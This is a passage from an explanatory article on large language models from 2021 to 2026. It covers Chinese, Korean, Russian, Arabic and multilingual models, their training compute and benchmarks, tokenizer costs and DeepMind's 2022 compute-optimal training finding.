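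The pattern was similar in fact-checking. Given a claim without evidence, the larger models were better at separating true claims from false ones, but no better at separating false claims from those that the evidence could not settle. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models had learned more facts but had no deeper understanding of misinformation.

There was no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so these results cannot show whether accuracy rose gradually or suddenly. Google tested all three sizes of PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many research groups. On some tasks, such as matching a short story to a proverb, accuracy rose far more between 62 and 540 billion parameters than between 8 and 62 billion. On others, it rose steadily or hardly at all. Researchers still dispute whether such jumps reflect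 sudden new abilities or result from how the tests are scored.

Differences in scores between developers' models depended on more than size. Gopher scored 71.6% on the high-school reading test, while Megatron-Turing NLG, with almost twice as many parameters, scored 47.9%. The larger model did better on three common-sense tests, but by at most 4.1 points. Gopher's training text probably helped, since it included more books than GPT-3's and had gone through several stages of filtering. But the text alone cannot explain the reading result, because the smaller Gopher models were trained on the same collection and scored close to chance.

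On several collections of text, the loss of the Gopher models followed a power law from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but at 280 billion it was clearly above the predicted line. Rae and colleagues suggested that either the power law was breaking down or the largest model had not been trained for long enough. DeepMind's Chinchilla supported the second explanation in 2022, when it outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text.

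## Chinese-language models larger than GPT-3, 2021 to 2023

Chinese developers first passed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in April 2021. By March 2023 they had described dense models with 207, 246 and 260 billion parameters and several sparse ones with more than a trillion. Most of the models whose training compute can be estimated used less than GPT-3, and some used far less. Two of the largest mainly demonstrated that a computer system could hold that many parameters.

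Developers in China had practical reasons to build their own models, since GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text and OpenAI did not offer access to it in China. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveyed 26 Chinese models of language, images and video. The earliest was CPM, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in December 2020. Alibaba's PLUG followed in April 2021 with 27 billion parameters.

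### PanGu-α

A week after PLUG, a team from Huawei, Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab (PCNL) announced PanGu-α. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe three dense versions in *PanGu-α*, with 2.6, 13.1 and 207 billion parameters. The team usually rounds the largest figure to 200 billion.

No public collection of Chinese text was big enough, so Zeng and colleagues gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data from web pages, encyclopedias, news and e-books. They removed web pages that had fewer than 150 characters or were less than 60% Chinese, and cut out navigation bars and repeated paragraphs. They then discarded pages with more than three words from a list of 724 sensitive terms, and pages that classifiers marked as spam or low quality. Finally, they deleted near-duplicates across all the sources. This left 1.1 terabytes, or 1.4% of the raw data. PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*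 gives the size of the filtered data as about 250 billion tokens.

The smallest PanGu-α has as many parameters as CPM, but it scored higher on 14 of 16 Chinese tasks when both models received examples. Zeng and colleagues think this was mainly because PanGu-α's training text was more varied.

The largest version's parameters alone take up about 750 gigabytes, and training needs several times more, but each of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips had only 32 gigabytes of memory. Zeng and colleagues used 2,048 of these chips and combined five techniques to divide the work and save memory.

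| Technique | How it works | In the largest PanGu-α |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Copies of the model process different text and combine their updates | 16 copies |
| Operator-level parallelism | Several chips share the calculations within a layer | 8 chips |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different chips hold different layers | 16 groups of 4 layers |
| Optimizer parallelism | The copies divide up the extra values needed to update the parameters, instead of each storing all of them | Divided among the 16 copies |
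| Rematerialization | Chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed | Within each layer |

Each copy of the model occupied 16 × 8 = 128 chips, with about 1.6 billion parameters per chip, and 16 copies filled the cluster. The layout depended on how fast the chips could communicate. Chips in the same server have the fastest connections, so they shared the calculations within a layer, which require the most communication. Servers in the same rack held successive groups of layers, and different racks held different copies. Rematerialization saves memory but adds about a third to the arithmetic, because the chips process each token a second time.

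According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped training the largest version after 40 billion tokens. The formula used for the earlier models gives

6 × 207 billion × 40 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^22 operations,

which is 16% of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao give 5.8 × 10^22 in one place and 796 petaflop/s-days, or 6.9 × 10^22, in another. The higher figure is close to what the formula gives if it includes the recalculation. By any of these estimates, PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but took less than a quarter of the compute. It trained on about one token for every five parameters, compared with 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3, and used only a sixth of the text that the team had prepared.

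Ding and Xiao cite the early stop as evidence that a lack of compute held back some Chinese models. But the cluster was large enough to train the model for longer. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* gives each chip's speed as 256 trillion operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, 2,048 chips could have matched GPT-3's training compute in about four weeks, but Zeng and colleagues moved half the chips to other experiments midway through the run.

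The next table shows the published results for the three versions. The task scores are percentages from tests in which the model received examples.

| | 2.6 billion | 13 billion | 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 2.64 | 2.58 | 2.49 |
| Perplexity on held-out web text | 19.33 | 17.69 | 15.59 |
| General-knowledge questions (WebQA) | 23.7 | 31.2 | not reported |
| Choosing the right idiom (CHID) | 66.6 | 70.9 | not reported |
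| Working out what a pronoun refers to (CLUEWSC2020) | 72.7 | 78.6 | not reported |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI) | 51.2 | 46.2 | not reported |

The 13-billion-parameter version did better than the smallest one on most tasks, but not at judging whether one sentence follows from another. PCNL said there were no scores for the largest version because running it, with files of about a terabyte, took so much time and labour. It promised results later.

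Judging by perplexity, the largest version was the best of the three at predicting text, but by less than its size would suggest. Its loss was about 4% lower than that of the 13-billion-parameter version. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for parameters predicts a 19% reduction for a similar increase in size, provided the model has enough training text. The comparison is rough because their law came from English text, but Zeng and colleagues also concluded that their models were undertrained, because the loss was still falling when they stopped training.

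The other evidence for the largest version's abilities is samples of its writing. Zeng and colleagues judged about 90% of the poetry, summary, dialogue and fiction samples acceptable. Longer answers were less coherent. One answer, on how to train a cat, contradicted itself by warning against washing with hot water because cats tolerate heat well.

Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that the most interesting parts of the model were its dataset and its extension to Chinese, since it otherwise resembled GPT-3. Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA, had compared such projects to an oil-rich country building a very tall skyscraper, which takes money and engineering but does not advance science.

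The follow-up paper *Pengcheng-PanGu* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2022) calls PanGu-α the first fully open-source model of its kind with 200 billion parameters. PCNL's page has download links for the two smaller versions but not the largest.

### Wu Dao 2.0

BAAI released a set of models called Wu Dao 1.0 in March 2021 and announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June. The new release included a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and the training data came to 4.9 terabytes of text and images. Global Times reported that the model had broken the record of 1.6 trillion set by Google's Switch Transformer. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* said it could do everything GPT-3 could, and more.

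BAAI had written software called FastMoE to train the model. FastMoE worked with PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework, and ran on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs), whereas Google's mixture-of-experts system needed Google's own chips and software. BAAI published the code, so other researchers could build sparse models too.

Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3, so the claim that it had overtaken GPT-3 is correct by that measure. Total parameter count is not very informative for a sparse model, as Switch Transformer had already shown, and BAAI did not publish the information needed to compare the two models in other ways. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, outsiders cannot calculate its training compute.

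At BAAI's 2021 conference, its developers compared Wu Dao 2.0 with GPT-3 and several image models and claimed the best results on nine international benchmarks. Tsinghua University repeats BAAI's statement that Wen Hui, one part of the project, came close to human performance at poetry in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine's work from a person's. Tang Jie, BAAI's vice director of academics, said that passing the Turing test in general was a goal.

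These results do not show that the largest model was better than GPT-3. Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, and some of the nine benchmarks tested image labelling and image generation, which GPT-3 could not do. Ding and Xiao add that the language scores may not be comparable, because the two teams may have worded their prompts differently. Other work also provided little evidence that a sparse model could match GPT-3 on tasks without fine-tuning. In October 2021, Wu, Zhao and colleagues wrote in *Yuan 1.0* that they knew of no mixture-of-experts model that anyone had tested without fine-tuning.

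The published parts of Wu Dao 2.0 each had far fewer than 1.75 trillion parameters. The language model CPM-2 had a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion. The image generator CogView had 4 billion, and WenLan 2.0, which works with both images and text, had 5.3 billion. BAAI also released 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English, which Huawei later used. Tsinghua and BAAI released their next large language model in 2022, a dense one with 130 billion parameters.

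### M6-10T and BaGuaLu

In the October 2021 paper *M6-10T*, Lin, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba described a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters, the largest up to that time. They trained it in around ten days on only 512 Nvidia V100 GPUs.

Their method begins with a model in which every layer uses the same parameters. A 36-layer model then stores only one layer's worth, which leaves memory for larger batches and reduces communication between chips. Later in training, each layer gets its own copy of the shared parameters, which can then change independently. Lin and colleagues tried this on a dense model with 1.4 billion parameters. On 48 GPUs, the version with shared layers, which had only about 90 million parameters, processed 248 text samples per second, while the full version processed 48. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, they also kept some of the parameters in the main memory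 of the GPUs' host computers.

The evidence for the finished model's quality was its log perplexity, which was better than that of M6-T, Alibaba's earlier trillion-parameter model. This shows that the system worked and that training was lowering the loss, but not what the model could do. Training was also very short for a model of this size. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion operations per second, so 512 of them could have done at most 5.5 × 10^22 operations in ten days, or 18% of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao estimate that the training used a tenth of that maximum. All the layers started the second stage as identical copies and had little time to diverge.

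In April 2022, Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and the state-sponsored Zhejiang Lab published a still larger demonstration, BaGuaLu. It ran on a new Sunway supercomputer with Chinese-made processors. Ding and Xiao's table lists a sparse model with 14.5 trillion parameters and a system "able to train up to 174T". Elsewhere they describe the 174-trillion-parameter model as already trained, which confuses the system's capacity with the model's size. The developers called BaGuaLu "brain-scale", comparing it with the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. Ding and Xiao list no scores for it on language tasks.

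Both projects solved engineering problems, and several people behind M6-10T later worked on Alibaba's widely used Qwen models. But the parameter counts of 10 trillion and 174 trillion show how much memory a system could manage, and they do not belong in a ranking of language models by ability.

### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, was a dense model with 245.7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs. Xinzhiyuan (2021) announced it as the world's largest AI model, although Alibaba had described the larger M6-10T a few days earlier. Wu and colleagues claimed the record only for dense models, but Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, in the same month.

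Inspur designed its model to keep the GPUs busy. Pipeline parallelism leaves some chips idle while they wait for results from others, and the idle time grows with the number of groups the layers are split into. Wider layers give each chip more calculation to do for every exchange of data. Wu and colleagues therefore used 76 layers, as in Jurassic-1, which are fewer and wider than GPT-3's. Their GPUs ran at 45% of maximum speed, compared with 36% for Megatron-Turing NLG.

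The Yuan team also built a larger collection of Chinese text than the PanGu-α team. They extracted 12.2 terabytes of Chinese articles from 866 terabytes of web data, then reduced this to 4.2 terabytes using a list of 9,759 sensitive words and a classifier for advertisements and poor writing. Books, news and encyclopedias brought the total to 5 terabytes. If that text had as many tokens per byte as PanGu-α's, it contained over a trillion tokens, and Yuan was trained on only about a sixth of them. The supply of Chinese text therefore did not limit the training of either model.

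Ding and Xiao name Yuan 1.0 as a Chinese model that surpassed GPT-3 in training compute, with 4,095 petaflop/s-days compared with about 3,650. The two numbers do not measure the same thing. The usual formula gives

6 × 245.7 billion × 180 billion ≈ 2.65 × 10^23 operations,

or 3,070 petaflop/s-days. Replacing the 6 with an 8 gives 4,095, so Yuan's figure evidently includes the recalculation that saves memory, while GPT-3's does not. Counted in the same way, Yuan took about 84% of GPT-3's compute.

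Wu and colleagues, unlike the M6-10T team, tested their models on a range of Chinese tasks, including classifying news, choosing idioms and answering questions. They reported the best results yet on Chinese benchmarks and that people had difficulty telling the model's articles from human ones. They also found that the designs that did best after fine-tuning tended to do worse without it, so earlier results from fine-tuned Chinese models were a poor guide to building a model like GPT-3.

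In December 2021, Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab released ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a dense model with 260 billion parameters. It was the largest dense Chinese model at the time, and it beat the best earlier results on 68 datasets. Baidu supplied Nvidia V100 chips and Peng Cheng Lab supplied Ascend 910s. ERNIE 3.0, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on 4 terabytes of text.

ERNIE 3.0 Titan's training compute is uncertain. Ding and Xiao's table lists 4.2 × 10^22 operations, but their text gives 3,634 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 operations. For a dense model of this size, the two figures correspond to about 27 billion and 200 billion training tokens. The higher compute figure is identical to GPT-3's published total, so it may be GPT-3's figure, carried over by mistake.

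### PanGu-Σ

Huawei's next large model, PanGu-Σ, had 1.085 trillion parameters, and its developers tested it much more thoroughly than the earlier trillion-parameter models from China had been tested. They trained it on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days, using only 512 Ascend 910 chips (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023).

Huawei's researchers built PanGu-Σ from the 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α, which has 40 layers. They kept the lower 32 layers unchanged and replaced the feed-forward part of each of the top 8 with 640 experts, all of which began as copies of the original. Each expert has about 210 million parameters, so the 5,120 experts have 1.07 trillion in total.

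PanGu-Σ sends tokens to experts by a fixed assignment instead of a learned router. Ren and colleagues divided the training text into 40 domains, such as Chinese, English, computer code, law and Korean, and gave each domain 16 experts per layer. Before training, they randomly assigned every token in the vocabulary to one of those 16. A given token in a Chinese text therefore always goes to the same expert in a given layer. This prevents most tokens from going to a few experts, as can happen with a learned router. It also lets a user extract the experts for one domain and run them without the others. The part needed for Chinese dialogue has about 38 billion parameters.

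Training a trillion-parameter model would normally take more than 1,000 of these chips. Ren and colleagues used half as many by moving the values used for updates to the host computers' main memory. Transferring these values back and forth was slow, so the system moved only those for experts that the current text had used, which made training 6.3 times as fast.

Each token passes through one expert per layer, so PanGu-Σ uses about 13 billion parameters per token, the same as the model it grew out of. Its training compute was therefore about

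6 × 13 billion × 329 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations,

or 8% of GPT-3's, not counting the earlier training of PanGu-α. Most of the parameters also got little practice. Four domains (Chinese, English, mixed Chinese and English, and code) provided 304 billion tokens. The other 36 shared about 25 billion, although they had 90% of the experts.

PanGu-Σ averaged 64.6 on 16 Chinese datasets when given no examples, compared with 60.7 for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and 48.6 for the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α. It beat ERNIE on 11 of the 16. Most of its lead over ERNIE came from five tests of filling in missing words or sentences, where it was ahead by almost 11 points on average. On the datasets without fill-in tests, the average difference was less than one point. The comparison with PanGu-α is less reliable because PanGu-α had to generate the answer on three of the fill-in tests, while the other two models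 chose from the words in the passage.

These results are still good for a model that did so little arithmetic per token. Chinese tasks need only the model's Chinese experts, so it outperformed a model of 260 billion parameters while effectively having about 38 billion.

### GLM-130B

GLM-130B was smaller than GPT-3 but probably came closest to it in training compute. Tsinghua University, BAAI and the start-up Zhipu AI released this dense model in August 2022. Tsinghua's *GLM-130B* reports that the model was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese and half English. This comes to at least 3.1 × 10^23 operations, about the same as for GPT-3.

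Ding and Xiao list only 4.6 × 10^22 operations, based on 96 Nvidia A100 chips running for two months. Even at full speed, 96 chips could have done only about half the operations that the parameter and token counts imply. The 96 probably refers to servers with eight chips each.

Because GLM-130B worked in both English and Chinese, its developers could compare it with English models. It scored 5.0% higher than GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and 0.9% higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. On seven Chinese datasets, without being given examples, it did 24% better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had twice as many parameters. These are the developers' own results, but outsiders could check them because the model could be downloaded and ran on a single server with eight GPUs, while the largest PanGu-α needed 64 chips.

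The next table puts the models for which an estimate is possible in order of release, with GPT-3 for comparison.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 207 billion | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.16 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
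| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | 260 billion | uncertain | 0.4 to 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.13 to 1.0 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| PanGu-Σ | 1,085 billion | 13 billion | 329 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.08 |

Of the models in the table, PanGu-Σ had the most parameters and took the least compute to train. None of them took nearly as much compute as Google's PaLM, which took eight times as much as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that the race to build larger models slowed after DeepMind released its Chinchilla results in 2022.

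### Funding, chips and access

Public money paid for much of this work. China's government had traditionally financed research through grants, but Ding and Xiao describe a shift towards large state-sponsored laboratories that fund models or help to build them. The science ministry and the Beijing city government support BAAI, which was founded in 2018. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou have provincial backing. These laboratories brought together university researchers, companies and computing power for models such as PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Alibaba and Inspur developed large models of their own.

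Most developers depended on American chips. Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the most common in the survey, and developers explicitly reported training without Nvidia GPUs for only 3 of the 26 projects. Huawei emphasized that PanGu-α ran on Chinese chips and software, and Baidu drew attention to its use of Chinese Ascend chips for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Compute was also scarce for some companies. Alibaba planned to train PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but stopped after 35 days.

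In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found that only four of the Chinese models or model platforms were open to the public: Yuan 1.0, GLM-130B, BAAI's Wu Dao platform and Baidu's Wenxin platform, which included the ERNIE models. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had to describe their background and how they planned to use the model. Ding and Xiao thought these restrictions were probably a response to the risk of misuse. About half of the 26 projects discussed such risks or other ethical questions in their papers or announcements, contrary to a common impression in the West that Chinese developers ignored them.

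## Large models in Korean, Russian, Arabic and other languages

Developers outside the United States and China also built models about the size of GPT-3. The South Korean internet company NAVER announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021. In 2022 the Russian company Yandex released YaLM, with 100 billion, and an international group of researchers released BLOOM, with 176 billion. Most Arabic models have been smaller, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

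None of these models was ever the largest in the world. HyperCLOVA had slightly fewer parameters than Huawei's PanGu-α from a month earlier, and NAVER claimed only the record for Korean. When BLOOM came out, Google's PaLM already had three times as many parameters. Solar Open 2, a South Korean model from July 2026, has 250 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

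### HyperCLOVA, YaLM and BLOOM

NAVER said that HyperCLOVA's training text was 97% Korean and contained 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-3's. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the Korean share of GPT-3's text at less than 0.02% of characters. It covers eight versions of HyperCLOVA with up to 82 billion parameters, but not the 204-billion-parameter version.

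The next table gives results for four of the eight models, each trained on 150 billion tokens and given a few examples of each task. The last row gives results for much smaller models that other researchers trained on labelled data for each task. The last two columns are BLEU scores for translation.

| Parameters | Judging film reviews | Reading comprehension | Sorting news by topic | English to Korean | Korean to English |
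|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 73.1 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 83.9 | 73.0 | 58.7 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| 13 billion | 87.9 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 27.8 | 7.9 |
| 82 billion | 88.2 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 31.8 | 10.4 |
| Models trained for the task | 89.7 | 86.7 | 82.6 | 40.4 | 40.3 |

The largest version came within two points of the specialized models on film reviews and reading, but it was very poor at translating into English. Kim and colleagues suspect it was trained on too little English. They also tried p-tuning, which trains a small extra network to supply part of the input and leaves the language model unchanged. With p-tuning, a 39-billion-parameter version scored 93.0 on film reviews, higher than every specialized model in the comparison.

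YaLM's training text was about 75% Russian and 25% English. According to Yandex's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b*, nearly half of the total came from Russian web pages in Yandex's search index, which the company filtered from about 100 terabytes to 1. News made up 12% and books 10%. Training took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips. The documentation includes no test scores, so YaLM's abilities are hard to compare with those of other models. Yandex's main claim, quoted in The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*, was that no larger GPT-like model had a licence permitting commercial use. Meta offered its 175-billion-parameter model only to researchers.

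BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration that began with the company Hugging Face and language researchers in France and grew to more than 1,200 people. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022) describes a dense model trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. A French public grant paid for three and a half months of training on 384 A100 GPUs in a government-funded supercomputer. Anyone could download the model, under a licence that prohibited 13 kinds of use.

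The next table applies the usual formula to these models and Solar Open 2. NAVER did not say how many tokens it used to train the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA, so the table shows the 82-billion-parameter version that the company offered to its product designers.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Languages | Training compute | Compute relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
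| HyperCLOVA (82B) | 82 billion | 82 billion | 300 billion | 97% Korean | 1.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| YaLM | 100 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion | 75% Russian, 25% English | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.6 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 176 billion | 366 billion | 46 languages, 30% English | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 11.9 trillion | Over 80% English | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.4 |

### The supply of text

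A larger model needs more text to train on, and the amount available varies greatly between languages. BLOOM's training dataset, ROOTS, totaled 1.61 terabytes.

| Language | Gigabytes | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16% |
| French | 208 | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 | 11% |
| Programming languages | 175 | 11% |
| Portuguese | 79 | 5% |
| Arabic | 75 | 5% |
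| Vietnamese | 44 | 3% |
| Hindi | 25 | 1.5% |
| Swahili | 0.24 | 0.015% |
| Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.006% |

These sizes partly reflect who took part in BigScience. The project started with eight widely spoken languages and later added others if at least three fluent participants agreed to choose the sources. ROOTS has no Russian, Korean, Japanese or German, although plenty of text exists in all four.

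Companies with a popular national website have an advantage, because they hold text that outsiders may not be able to collect. Kim and colleagues at NAVER, which runs South Korea's largest internet platform, assembled 562 billion tokens, nearly half of them from blogs. That was more than the 82-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA used. Yandex had less spare text and trained on parts of its collection up to three times. BLOOM was trained on all 341 billion tokens of the ROOTS corpus, then on another 25 billion repeated tokens.

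The shortage is far more severe for many African languages. Figures from Le Scao and colleagues work out to about 50 million tokens for Swahili and 19 million for Yoruba, at the ROOTS average of 4.7 bytes per token. They say that each language had fewer than 50,000 tokens, but this appears to be a mistake.

Even 50 million tokens were enough for BLOOM to translate usefully from Swahili. It scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, compared with 30.4 for M2M-100, a small model built for translation. From English into Swahili, BLOOM scored 20.5 and M2M-100 scored 26.9. BLOOM was evidently better at translating into English than into Swahili, much as HyperCLOVA was better at translating into Korean than out of it. With Yoruba, BLOOM failed in both directions, scoring 4.1 into English and 2.6 from English. Related languages can make up for missing text. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which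 was not in ROOTS but closely resembles Portuguese.

### How tokenizers raise the cost

Many tokenizers, including GPT-3's, use byte-level byte-pair encoding. It starts with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a single token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. An English letter takes one byte, but a Korean character, which represents a whole syllable, takes three. If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary fills with pieces of English words, and a Korean character may remain split into three tokens.

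Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) measures the effect on current models. Solar Open 2's tokenizer, which Upstage built with extra Korean in the sample, averages 5.40 bytes per token on general Korean text. The best tokenizer from a model that was not Korean, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, averages 4.36. For a million bytes of Korean, the number of tokens is therefore

Solar Open 2: 1,000,000 / 5.40 ≈ 185,000

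Qwen3.5: 1,000,000 / 4.36 ≈ 229,000

Qwen3.5's tokenizer uses 24% more tokens for the same text. Upstage found that other foreign tokenizers used up to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own, or about 352,000 for this text. A tokenizer that had learned no Korean would use one token per byte, or a million tokens.

Training a model of a given size on this text therefore takes 24% more arithmetic with Qwen3.5's tokenizer, and running the model on it takes more too. The text also takes up more of the limited number of tokens that a model can process at once.

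A larger vocabulary reduces the problem. BLOOM's has 250,680 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-3's. Le Scao and colleagues wanted BLOOM's tokenizer to need at most 10% more tokens than tokenizers built for single languages. It met that target for English, French, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi but not for Arabic, where it used 1.34 tokens per word and the Arabic tokenizer used 1.16. The extra vocabulary enlarges the embedding table, which holds about 3.6 billion parameters in the full BLOOM, or 2% of the total, but 46% of the 559 million parameters in the smallest version.

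Tokenizers affect quality as well as cost. Korean attaches particles and endings to its words, and Kim and colleagues used a tokenizer that separates these before it looks for common pairs. They trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in the tokenizer. The model with their tokenizer scored 58.7 at sorting news by topic, and the one with ordinary byte-level encoding scored 48.3. The third model, whose tokenizer started from whole characters, scored 23.9. Its vocabulary lacked some Korean characters, including one in the word for "project", so it could not read certain headlines. Separating particles and endings also improved reading comprehension but made translation into English slightly worse.

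### National models against larger multilingual ones

Training on many languages might weaken a model in each of them, because the languages share the same parameters and compute. Le Scao and colleagues found no such weakening in English. Given one example per task, BLOOM matched or beat OPT-175B, Meta's mainly English model of the same size, on a set of language-understanding tests. This is weak evidence, since both models scored close to chance on most of the tests.

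Jais, a 13-billion-parameter model from the United Arab Emirates, was trained on Arabic and English together. According to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), its chat version scored 11.7 to 15.3 points higher on Arabic tests than models trained only on Arabic. Those models were much smaller, so size explains at least part of the gap. The strongest earlier model in the comparison, a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM with further training on many tasks, was also multilingual.

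Models built for one country do best on questions about its culture. NAVER compared its later model, HyperCLOVA X, with OpenAI's GPT-4. The two were almost equal on the Korea-specific part of a general exam, at 55.2 and 54.9. HyperCLOVA X led by 84.1 to 68.2 on HAE-RAE, a test of Korean language and culture, and by 70.7 to 38.6 on common knowledge in South Korea. NAVER also says that HyperCLOVA X learned from 6,500 times as much Korean as GPT-4, but it gave the same number for HyperCLOVA and GPT-3 in 2021, and OpenAI has not published the make-up of GPT-4's training text.

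A model specialized for Arabic has clearly beaten a general one of the same size. *Jais 2* (2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.7 on AraGen, which rates written answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 61.3, although it dates from 2024.

Developers can also start from a large general model and train it further on Arabic. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) describes a model built this way from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. It averaged 80.2 on seven Arabic tests and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on average. The previous leader, a 72-billion-parameter model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, averaged 75.9. Falcon-H1-Arabic, from Abu Dhabi, averaged 74.9 with only 34 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than either, so the new model's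 lead may come from its size, the Arabic training or both.

In September 2026, the Saudi state-owned company HUMAIN similarly commissioned an Arabic model, humain-m3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Jais came out three years earlier, although Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) calls humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic.

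South Korea's government supported Solar Open 2 through a programme for "sovereign" models, meaning openly available ones that the country develops itself. Even so, more than 80% of the model's pretraining text is English, a far larger share than in HyperCLOVA's. Upstage tested it on Ko-GDPval, a set of 170 Korean office tasks from 58 occupations. Each task requires finished work, such as a report or spreadsheet.

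| Model | Total parameters | Ko-GDPval score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 86.9 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 85.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 trillion | 84.6 |
| Solar Open 1 | 102 billion | 3.4 |

Solar Open 2 almost equalled a model more than six times its size, but size made little difference on this test. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, scored less than two points below V4-Pro. Upstage also designed the test and trained Solar Open 2 on similar office tasks, including Korean ones. That training probably mattered more than knowledge of Korean. Solar Open 1 scored 73.3 on HAE-RAE, almost the same as its successor's 73.8, yet it could hardly do the office tasks.

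Across nine Korean tests, Solar Open 2 averaged 85.4 and V4-Flash 84.9. Solar Open 2 was ahead in language, culture, law and finance, and slightly behind in mathematics and medicine. The difference was clearer in a blind comparison of 835 Korean exchanges, where judges preferred Solar Open 2's answer 44% of the time and V4-Flash's 27%, with the widest margins on alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes those margins to questions whose right answer depends on Korean norms, such as how to treat a disputed national issue.

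## The 2022 finding that large models were trained on too little text

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest language models had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training tokens. They concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.

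### Three estimates of the best split

Most of the experimental models had more than 500 million parameters, and the largest had 16 billion. Many of those that Kaplan and colleagues trained in 2020 had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each and recorded the loss throughout. For 1,500 amounts of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss at that point.
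- **Equal-compute runs.** They chose nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each, giving the smaller models more text. The loss was high for the smallest and largest models and lowest in between, and a parabola fitted to the points located the minimum.
- **A formula.** They fitted an equation for the loss to the final results of all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

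The next table gives the resulting exponents and what they imply for a hundredfold increase in compute.

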